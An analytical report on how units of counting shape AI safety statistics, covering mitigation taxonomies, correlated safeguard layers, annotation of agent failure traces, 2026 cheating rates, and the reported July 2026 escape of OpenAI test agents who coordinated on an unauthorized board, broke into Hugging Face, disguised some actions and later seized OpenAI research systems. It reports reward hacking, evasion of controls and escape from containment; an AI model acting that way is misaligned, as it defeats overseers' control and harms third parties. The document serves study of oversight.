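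It's also debatable whether every combined entry was a mistake. The researchers treated the human division into entries as correct, but their database puts auditing, red-teaming and staged release in one entry. Several authors cross-checked the classifications, but the paper gives no agreement figure and describes no test of whether two people would extract the same entries. Lloyd George (2025) wrote in *Explore the Frameworks in the AI Risk Mitigation Database* that the team was also conducting a systematic review, which would be a good opportunity for such a test.

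The models in the trial date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may extract mitigations more reliably. Members of the team have since used models on a much larger scale. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a joint project that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, as part of a pilot to classify more than 950 governance documents. The documents were already separate units, so the problem that had made extraction difficult didn't arise.

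### Layers that fail together

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers are adopting defense in depth, which combines safeguards to limit the damage if one fails. Readers may therefore assume that a longer list of safeguards means stronger protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

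Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of failures. If they miss independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them always miss the same failures, the second of the pair adds nothing, and the share is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If all three always miss the same failures, the share is 10%.

A finely divided list can make one safeguard look like several. Suppose a company's only safeguard is a program that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for prohibited content. The MIT taxonomy gives "input/output filtering systems" as an example of model safety engineering, and "content filtering mechanisms" and "prohibited content detection" as examples of content safety controls. The company could truthfully claim all three. If the program misses 10% of failures, a reader who took the three for independent layers with that same miss rate would expect only 0.1% to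 get through.

Suppose a list has *k* entries but only *m* independent mechanisms, each of which misses a share *p* of failures. A reader who counts every entry as independent expects a joint miss rate of *p*ᵏ, but the true rate is *p*ᵐ, which is higher by a factor of (1/*p*)ᵏ⁻ᵐ. Each duplicate makes the system look ten times safer if *p* is 10% and 100 times safer if *p* is 1%, so the error is larger when the safeguards are better.

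Different safeguards can still fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged training on human feedback vulnerable to five of the conditions, and training on feedback from another AI vulnerable to the same five plus a sixth. The MIT taxonomy lists versions of both techniques as separate examples of alignment measures.

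Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and a shared weakness doesn't mean two techniques will always fail at the same time. Their result also depends on the choice of units, since splitting one shared condition into two would increase the overlap.

Most pairs of safeguards probably lie between full independence and complete overlap. If two safeguards have the same miss rate *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

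joint miss rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With a miss rate of 10%, even a modest correlation of 0.2 raises the joint rate from 1% to 2.8%.

Researchers have measured this kind of dependence in AI systems that check the work of other AI systems. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges both missed nearly five times as many harmful actions as they would have if their errors were independent. An AI judge paired with fixed rules came close to the number expected under independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between accurate models.

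*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) expresses the overlap as a smaller number of independent units. The errors of its ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and together they provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches a standard formula for *n* sources with equal correlation *r*, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. The figure measures how much information the combined votes provide, so it can't be used directly to calculate how often all ten judges would miss the same failure.

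An analyst estimating protection should count mechanisms that can fail separately, much as the CVE program counts software flaws that can be fixed separately. Their failures may still be correlated, and the estimate should allow for that. Many entries in the MIT database don't belong in this calculation. Whistleblower protection and published documentation, for example, can reduce risk, but they don't intercept a fixed share of failures.

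Saeri and colleagues don't claim that their entries are independent layers. They acknowledge that the taxonomy doesn't assess effectiveness, cost or interactions between measures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also publishes instructions for AI assistants that use its data, including one to separate mitigations from evidence that the mitigations work.

### The case for fine splitting

People who carry out or check safeguards have good reasons to divide them finely. One entry in the database recommends a framework for integrating AI systems that includes architecture review, compatibility testing and validation. If a company has done the first two but not the third, an auditor can't accurately mark the entry as complete or incomplete. With a separate entry for each, the auditor can see what is missing, and the company can give each task to a different person.

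Saeri and colleagues suggest that auditors use the taxonomy to break a broad review into specific areas, and that regulators use it to turn general duties, such as implementing "appropriate risk controls", into measurable criteria. Splitting entries finely is also easier to undo than combining them, because an analyst can merge separate entries later but would have to return to the source to divide a compound one.

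The drawback appears when someone turns the checklist into a score. Suppose a company has completed all five parts of an incident response plan but has no staged release process, the only other measure on the list. It scores 83% if the five parts are separate items and 50% if the plan is one item, though neither percentage measures how safe the company's systems are.

A database can serve both purposes by keeping the entries separate and recording which ones depend on the same mechanism. Unified Compliance does something similar by linking each requirement in a document to the identifier of a common control. If the MIT database let companies record their safeguards this way, the three filtering entries would share one identifier. An auditor could then check all three entries, and an analyst estimating the company's protection would count them as one layer.

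## Failures in the logs of AI agents: per step, per run or per task

Developers can read AI agents' logs to learn how often the agents fail. Software records each attempt at a task, called a run, as a trace that lists the steps the agent took. Unlike news stories or policy documents, traces are already divided into units, but an analyst still has to decide what to count, because a failure can be one step, several steps, or something the agent never did.

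### Three datasets, three units

Three datasets from 2025 count failures in different units. Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Annotators read a whole trace and record which modes it contains, so a trace gets the same label whether an agent ignores one message from another agent or eight.

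Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, marked individual errors. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging worked through 148 traces span by span. A span is one recorded operation, such as a call to a language model or a tool. For each error they noted the span, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact. They recorded 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace. (A breakdown in the appendix adds up to 835 errors in 149 traces, apparently a slip.)

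*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) labels only one step in each failed run. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts named the agent most responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. This design makes the number of recorded errors equal to the number of failed runs. The guideline required annotators to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

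| Dataset | Unit | Units per trace | Reported agreement | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | A failure mode present in a trace | Up to 14 | Kappa of 0.88 for three annotators on 15 traces | Which modes a trace contains |
| TRAIL | An error at a span | 5.7 on average | Reviewers changed about 5.4% of spans in 63 traces | Whether reviewers accepted the annotations |
| Who&When | The decisive step | 1 | Consensus after discussion, with no kappa | The final choice of agent and step |

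### What the agreement figures leave out

Suppose two annotators check ten traces of 20 steps each for a single failure mode, the agent ignoring instructions. Both find it in the same five traces, so their kappa per trace is 1. But in each of those traces, Annotator A found one error and Annotator B found four, all at different steps from A's.

Annotator A would count five errors and annotator B 20. If they had marked individual steps, they would have agreed on 87.5% of the 200 steps, slightly below the 88% expected by chance, giving a kappa of −0.04. Kappa for whole traces is the same whether the annotators found identical errors or entirely different ones.

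MAST's 0.88 therefore supports claims about how many traces contain a mode, but not about how many errors occurred or where. The same limit applies to the language model that Cemri and colleagues used as an automatic annotator. Its labels matched the experts' with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites these figures as a benchmark for its own labels.

TRAIL does record locations, but reviewers checked them by revising existing annotations, which is a weaker test than having two people annotate the same traces independently. The reviewers went over 30 traces from SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and 33 from GAIA, a set of questions that require research. They changed 5.63% of the SWE-Bench spans and 5.31% of the GAIA spans, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement between annotators. However, reviewers who start from someone else's annotations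 may accept errors they would not have marked themselves, and may miss errors that the first annotator missed.

The percentages also include spans with no errors. Only 19% of SWE-Bench spans and 39% of GAIA spans in the dataset contain an error. If the reviewed traces were typical, the changes would equal about 30% of the SWE-Bench spans with errors and 14% of the GAIA ones. These are not exact revision rates, because some changes may have added error labels to spans that had none, but they make the agreement look weaker.

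A third of the SWE-Bench changes concerned "resource abuse", which includes repeated tool calls. These errors are hard to assign to a single step because each call may be reasonable on its own. If an agent runs the same search five times, an annotator could mark the second call, the last call, or all four repeats.

In Who&When, the annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. Zhang and colleagues chart the initial disagreement on the uncertain cases, but this doesn't show how often two experts would have picked the same step across all 184 logs. Chance agreement would also depend on log length. A random guess finds the annotated step 19% of the time in logs from the automatically generated systems, which have at most ten steps, and 4% of the time in logs from the hand-built system, which have up to 130.

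A better test would have two people mark the same traces independently, then measure their agreement with a coefficient for unitizing. If each person marks only a single decisive step, reporting exact and near matches along with the rate expected by chance would be enough.

### How close is close enough?

Counting near matches can change which method looks best. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive step. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, it repeatedly halved the log, keeping the half more likely to contain the mistake. The table gives the results for the 58 logs from the hand-built system.

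| What counts as correct | Whole log at once | Step by step | Repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right agent | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| The exact step | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Within one step | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| Within two steps | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Within five steps | 43% | 34% | 36% |

Reading a log step by step is best for finding the exact step where a failure occurred, while reading the whole log is best for finding the agent or the general area. The step-by-step method's lead on exact steps is only about two logs, although it also led on the 126 shorter logs. The percentages come from GPT-4o, an old model, so they are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

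Although all three methods had low accuracy on individual logs, they all correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive mistakes overall. A team could have used that result to decide which agent to improve, but it could not have relied on the step the methods identified when repairing a particular run.

### Broad and narrow failure types

Later researchers have varied how detailed the categories are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed traces into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. The researchers drew random samples of different sizes to see how many categories appeared in each.

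A sample of 50 traces contained every category at the two broader levels, but only 81% of the specific labels. A sample of 500 contained 95% of those labels, and a sample of 2,000 contained 99%. Rare failures such as sycophancy and misreading a tool's output appeared last. A small study can therefore show that a broad kind of failure occurs, but it can't rule out a specific one. A failure present in one trace in 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50.

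This experiment tests whether a sample reveals the categories, not whether annotators agree on them. *MAESTRO* (2026) provides some evidence on agreement. Three additional AI judges received the same definitions, along with each system's final response and the correct answer, and they sometimes disagreed about the specific cause of failure. They did not have the trace, so some of the disagreement may be due to missing information. For example, a run that never finishes is easy to recognize as it happens but harder from its last message.

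Unlike MAST's creators, *Ask Your Advisor* gives each failed run one primary label and counts any additional modes separately. It reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary label. Using one primary label per run prevents a run with many problems from dominating the main count, but someone has to decide which problem is primary, and a failure mode that often accompanies worse ones will seem rare.

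The researchers also note that some MAST failure modes can occur only when agents communicate. An agent working alone can't ignore another agent's advice, so including its runs in the denominator would make that failure look less common. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for teams whose agents each keep private records. Three MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, require a shared process and so don't arise in these teams, while some of these teams' failures have no equivalent in MAST. Comparing total failures between the two kinds of system would partly measure which failures each taxonomy can record.

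### One mistake or six

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize sales for March, and at step 3 the agent opens the file for May. Its next five steps calculate the wrong total, draw the wrong chart and so on. An analyst could count one failure, or six if each wrong step counts separately.

TRAIL's annotators judge each span in turn, so they can make six entries. They don't record which earlier error caused a later one, so merging the six entries later would require rereading the trace. Who&When would have one entry for the run, and MAST would have one for each failure mode present.

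Cascades like this can change which failure looks most common. Take 20 failed runs, again with invented numbers. In each of eight runs, the agent misreads the task and makes five bad tool calls as a result. In each of the other 12, its only error is to stop before it has finished.

| Failure | Every error | Runs that contain it | Runs where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | 8 | 8 | 8 |
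| Bad tool call | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Stopped early | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Bad tool calls make up two thirds of all errors, so a developer who counted every error would start there. But fixing them wouldn't rescue any runs, since the agent would still be doing the wrong task. Fixing early stopping would rescue 12 runs. Fixing the misreading would rescue only eight but prevent 48 of the 60 errors, which might make it the better choice if each bad call costs money or can damage a customer's files.

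In TRAIL, formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of all errors, but frequency alone doesn't make them the most urgent to fix. Deshpande and colleagues rated about 44% of the errors in the group that includes these two types as low impact, and warned that rarer failures, such as an unavailable service, can be catastrophic.

Counting only the first cause of a failure requires judging what would have happened without it. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, assuming the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps change as needed to be correct. If several mistakes qualify, they count the earliest.

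This definition can attribute too much of a failure to an early mistake. Suppose one agent opens the wrong file at step 3 and another, for unrelated reasons, sends the finished report to the wrong person at step 9. Correcting step 3 makes the run succeed only if someone also corrects step 9. The definition allows both corrections, so the two independent mistakes count as one, at step 3.

Under the guideline for annotators, by contrast, when several agents make mistakes, annotators should choose the agent whose mistake was most serious. If they considered sending the report to the wrong person the most serious mistake, they would choose step 9. Even perfectly consistent annotators could therefore select different units in the same log depending on whether they applied the formal definition or the guideline.

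Rerunning the agent from the corrected step would give stronger evidence than reading the log, though an agent can behave differently each time. If the agent succeeded in seven of ten reruns with the correction and two of ten without it, the mistake would explain much of the failure but not all of it. The analyst would need to decide in advance how large a difference makes a mistake decisive.

Failures can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too, although such agents rarely did so alone.

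If one agent invents a cheat and 60 others copy it, anyone who has to redo the work needs to count 61 cases. But someone estimating how often agents invent cheats has only one case, and treating the 61 as independent would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. The remedies also differ, since keeping agents from seeing one another's submissions might prevent the copies but not the original. Rejecting the original may not be enough, since Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

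### Fifty violations, several rates

Suppose a developer tests an agent in 100 runs of 20 steps each, and in ten of those runs the agent breaks a rule in five steps. It broke a rule in 10% of runs but in only 2.5% of steps (50 out of 2,000). If the runs were five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the share of tasks with a violation could range from 10%, if the ten runs all came from two tasks, to 50%, if each came from a different task.

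The rate per run depends on how the violations cluster. If every step had an independent 2.5% chance of a violation, the share of runs with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.025)²⁰ = 40%

The actual share of runs with a violation is only 10% because the violations are concentrated in a few runs. If the first violation in each bad run sets off the other four, a monitor that stopped the run at the first one would prevent 40 of the 50 violations, but the rate per run would still be 10%.

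Longer runs increase the rate per run even if the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step. If runs had 100 steps instead of 20 and violations were independent, the same 2.5% rate per step would put at least one violation in 92% of runs. A rate per run from a short test can therefore make an agent look safer than it would be on a long job.

A rate per step avoids this problem but depends on how the software divides the log. Zhang and colleagues let the hand-built system run for up to 30 rounds, yet its logs have as many as 130 steps, partly because the agents' thoughts don't count as rounds. One error in such a run would be 3.3% of rounds or 0.8% of steps.

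TRAIL shows a reversal in real data. These figures follow from the totals in its appendix.

| Measure | GAIA | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spans per trace | 8.3 | 32.6 |
| Errors per trace | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Errors per 100 spans | 59 | 25 |
| Spans with at least one error | 39% | 19% |

The SWE-Bench agent made 1.7 times as many errors per trace as the GAIA agents, but the GAIA agents made 2.3 times as many per span. The share of traces with an error barely distinguishes them because nearly every trace has one. None of these measures compares the underlying models fairly, since the tasks differed and the researchers added restrictions to the SWE-Bench prompts to provoke errors.

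### Cheating rates published in 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, defines its cheating rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A run in which an agent cheats ten times counts the same as a run in which it cheats once. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

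Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. That can't be right, because there were only 25 scenarios, and one of them is already 4%. The published averages do set a minimum for the number of scenarios in which each model cheated at least once, because the 25 per-scenario rates must add up to 25 times the average and no single rate can exceed 100%.

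| Model | Average share of runs | Fewest scenarios with any cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16 |

Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate in some scenarios could be much higher than its 8% average. It might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or in 8% of runs in every scenario. In the first case a developer could look for a flaw in two kinds of task, while in the second the problem would be more general. The average can't distinguish these cases, but the rates for each scenario would.

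The average also depends on how the test's designers divide the scenarios. If a model always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, its rate is 4%. If the designers split that scenario into two similar ones, the rate rises to 7.7%, even though the model hasn't changed. Splitting scenarios could reverse the ranking of two models with similar rates, but it couldn't plausibly explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

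Other published rates use different denominators. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The first two rates below are those he reports for runs without any instruction against cheating. The last is the average pass rate, 41.5%, minus the average rate of passing honestly, 26.1%.

| Denominator | Share that involved cheating |
|---|---|
| Models (at least one cheat) | 95% |
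| Successful runs | 37.1% |
| All runs (ended in a pass through cheating) | 15.4% |

Kouremetis contrasts his result with two earlier audits. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful traces. The 37.1% is comparable in form to Meerkat's figure and is about 11 times as high. NIST divided by all logs, so the closer match to its figure is 15.4%, which is about 50 times as high. Comparing the 37.1% with NIST's figure would instead give a ratio of more than 120.

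Different denominators therefore explain some, but not most, of the apparent gap with NIST. NIST cautions that it analyzed old data with different models and numbers of samples, and that its review tool may have missed some cases. The audits may also differ in what the agents could do, such as search the web for published solutions.

Rates per model are the least informative for comparing risk. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models and caught all of them cheating. This shows that the problem isn't confined to one developer, but more testing makes such a result more likely. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a 21% chance of being caught at least once in 23 runs, and a 99% chance in 500.

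### Matching the unit to the purpose

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the failure rate per run, measured on tasks as long as its own, because a single violation may spoil the work or cause harm. It should also look at the results for each task. If all the failures come from two kinds of task, the company can keep those for its staff and give the agent the rest.

Rates per step suit engineers who design monitors. If a monitor examines every step and people review each alert, every violation it flags adds to their workload, even when several belong to one cascade. The engineers also need the number of harmless steps to estimate the number of false alarms.

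The decisive step is the best place to start when repairing an agent, if reruns confirm it. Labels on whole traces work better for surveying which problems occur in which systems. Marking every error helps developers who train or test automatic error detectors, because a detector that finds a real error shouldn't lose points just because annotators recorded only the first one.

Asking annotators for less detail doesn't necessarily save much effort. The three Who&When annotators spent about 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log, while the first annotation of a TRAIL trace took 30 to 40 minutes. The two sets of logs differ, but in both cases someone had to follow the agent's reasoning from beginning to end. Verification brought TRAIL's total to nearly two hours per trace.

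Annotators who read a trace closely enough to label each error could also record which earlier error, if any, caused it. With that information and the error's step, run and task, other researchers could count every error in a cascade or only the first, and calculate rates per step, per run or per task.

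## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: how many incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Both companies and an outside investigator published accounts of the attack. Even with detailed logs, the number of incidents remains unsettled, and lawyers and database maintainers have counted them in very different ways.

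The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11–13.

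On July 19, five agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026).

### One episode or two

OpenAI's report contains evidence for both answers. The company says the activity on its own infrastructure was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise. The July 19 actions came six days after that compromise ended, and some of the agents ran on a different model.

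But those agents also found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared software store, and used them to regain administrator access. The first episode therefore contributed to the second. An analyst who defines an incident as a causal chain could count one incident, while an analyst who requires the same actors, target and period would count two. METR's investigation can't settle which count is right, because OpenAI limited it to June 26 through July 13.

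The attack's start date is also unclear. Agents had already taken over the software store between June 26 and July 4, which OpenAI describes as a separate event. California's attorney general says the attack lasted about two and a half days, whereas Hugging Face said five, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. The longer figure probably includes some of the preparation.

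The table applies several counting rules to the Hugging Face attack and the July 19 actions.

| Unit | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 1 | Both episodes, linked by the reused material |
| Operation | 2 | The attack on Hugging Face and the July 19 actions |
| Evaluation run | At least 3 | Two or more runs in the attack and a separate one on July 19 |
| Organization | 6 | Hugging Face, four other services where agents used accounts, and OpenAI |
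| Agent | About 705 | 700 in the attack and five on July 19 |
| Action | About 17,600 | The attack on Hugging Face only |

Each of these counts involves further choices. In two of the four other accounts, the agents only read data, and leaving those two out would reduce the number of organizations to four. One of the other services was Modal, a cloud company, which says the agents compromised a customer's application but not Modal's own platform. Whether Modal belongs on the list depends on whether the unit is the company or the account holder.

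The 705 agents were not independent. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

### What the databases recorded

Under the AI Incident Database's campaign rule, the attack on Hugging Face qualifies for its own record because it has a distinct victim, date and response. The July 19 actions could qualify too, since OpenAI had to rebuild some of its systems afterwards. But Atherton and McGregor usually exclude model failures that stay within testing and have no consequential use, so an editor could reject the July 19 actions if the damage seemed too slight.

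A third record for the whole campaign would be harder to justify, because the model and the main target changed. Two records linked as related incidents would fit the rule best, though an editor could defend a single record.

The AI Incident Database's editors created one record for the break-in, *Incident 1604*. It is dated July 11 and lists both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties, but its description and notes don't mention July 19. The record had four reports in early August and 12 by late November, but still counted as one incident.

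The editors have divided similar episodes differently. One record covers 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites. Another, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, covers agents apparently linked to OpenAI that used a German programming wiki to coordinate. Break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations have separate records. In one break-in, a research model reportedly scanned about 9,000 internet targets and compromised a real company's application.

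At least 11 entries in the OECD monitor mention the break-in. The earliest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated July 21. The latest, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), is dated September 6. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles explains some of the repetition, but not why two entries are both dated July 28. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) covers four additional platforms, while OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) covers one of Modal's customers.

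Some entries also conflict on basic facts, which makes duplicates harder to detect. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the break-in to July 11 to 13, but OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to July 22, the day after OpenAI announced its role. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding tool, which doesn't match the company's account.

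Other entries cover too many events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covers events at Meta and Anthropic, and the September 6 entry also covers the German wiki. Seven of the 11 entries concern only the break-in and its aftermath. Merging them would leave five entries, four of which would still mix the break-in with other events.

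### What companies must report

Three laws require AI developers to report certain incidents.

| Law | Reportable incident | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
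| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations; or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

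None of the three says when linked events are one incident and when they are several.

The break-in may not have been reportable under California's SB 53, since no one has reported a death or injury. The most likely ground for reporting it is deception. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. SB 53 excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. It is harder to determine whether the agents' behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, as the law also requires.

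If the events did qualify, one report could cover both models in the Hugging Face attack, because SB 53 requires a report on any incident "pertaining to one or more" of a developer's models. The law doesn't specify whether the July 19 actions would need their own report.

Counting two events as one incident can bring a reporting deadline forward. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so California's 15-day deadline would fall on August 4. But OpenAI's staff had discovered the takeover of the software store on July 5. If the takeover and the break-in were one incident, a regulator could argue that the 15 days began on July 5 and ended on July 20. On the same reading, New York's deadline, had it been in force, would have passed on July 8, three days before the compromise of Hugging Face began.

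Counting one event as several incidents can raise the fine for not reporting it. If each unreported incident is a separate violation, a company would risk a fine of up to $1 million in either California or New York for one incident. For two incidents, it would risk up to $2 million in California and $4 million in New York.

Splitting an event into several incidents can also remove the duty to report it. California defines catastrophic risk partly by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". If two linked attacks each cause $600 million in damage, they pass the threshold only when counted as one incident.

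The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a rule on linked events. It sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and lets a company that has reported one incident add similar ones from the same period to that report. A regulator that counts reports could therefore undercount incidents. The EU's maximum fine depends on turnover, so the penalty there depends less on how events are divided than it does in the two states.

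The September 6 OECD entry mentions an EU investigation. Investigators may first have to decide which actions to count. The AI Act exempts testing of models before they reach the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that OpenAI sold commercially. Investigators might therefore count the actions of some agents in the attack but not others.

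### One occurrence or two at the World Trade Center

Insurance lawyers fought over a similar question after the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. The developer Larry Silverstein had leased the complex weeks earlier and arranged insurance of about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two planes struck the towers about 17 minutes apart. The insurers argued the attack was one occurrence, and Silverstein argued it was two, which would have doubled the limit to about $7 billion.

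The courts reached different answers for different insurers. Most had not issued final policies by the day of the attack, so a jury had to decide which draft terms bound each of them. One draft defined an occurrence as all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes". A federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the attack was a single occurrence under that definition.

Another draft did not define "occurrence". The court found the word ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury. In 2004, the jury decided that nine insurers were liable for two occurrences. Together, the verdicts allowed Silverstein to claim up to about $4.6 billion.

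In the World Trade Center insurance dispute, everyone agreed that there had been one plot, two planes and two towers. Whether that counted as one occurrence or two depended on the wording that bound each insurer. A definition based on a "series of similar causes" would probably make the Hugging Face attack and the July 19 actions one incident, since both involved agents escaping controls in the same research environment. Without a definition, a lawyer could argue for two by pointing to the different dates, models and victims.

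The precedent has limits because the juries were deciding what the parties to a contract had intended, while a court applying an AI law would look for the legislature's purpose. If that purpose was to warn regulators quickly, the court might require separate reports, even if an insurer would treat the same events as one loss. Legislators could avoid the dispute by defining a linked series and stating whether later events restart the deadline.

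### Counting violations in California

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure among "similar attacks" identified since the one on Hugging Face, so the Attorney General treats the two as separate.

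The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The unit counted is evidently larger than an agent, since the Hugging Face attack alone involved about 700 agents. But the figures don't show whether OpenAI counted runs, operations or something else.

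The state is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, and the suit names two OpenAI entities. The table shows how the maximum total would depend on what counts as one violation. The amounts are calculations, not claims from the suit, and the number of people in the last row is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two July operations | 2 | $10,000 |
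| Each acknowledged loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

The last row is more plausible than it may look, because part of the case is the claim that OpenAI deceived the public. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted violations of the state's false advertising law by the number of people who heard the false statements. If a court took the same approach here, the number of incidents would hardly affect the penalty for deception.

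Other remedies don't require a count. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Which conclusions depend on the count

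The choice of unit strongly affects how frequent such events appear. Ten surplus entries would barely change the OECD monitor's total of thousands of incidents, but they could outnumber all the other cases in a count of agents that escaped from tests.

The choice of unit can also change apparent trends. Of the 11 OECD entries, six are from July, four from August and one from September, all dated after the attack had ended. A chart of them would make it look as if agents kept breaking into Hugging Face for two more months. Similarly, someone comparing OpenAI's 27 disclosed incidents with the later figure of 80 might report that losses of control had tripled, but changes in what the company made public could explain the entire difference.

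The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and the company found that they had accessed five customer datasets. If an archive split the attack into more incidents, the average harm per incident would fall, but the total harm would stay the same.

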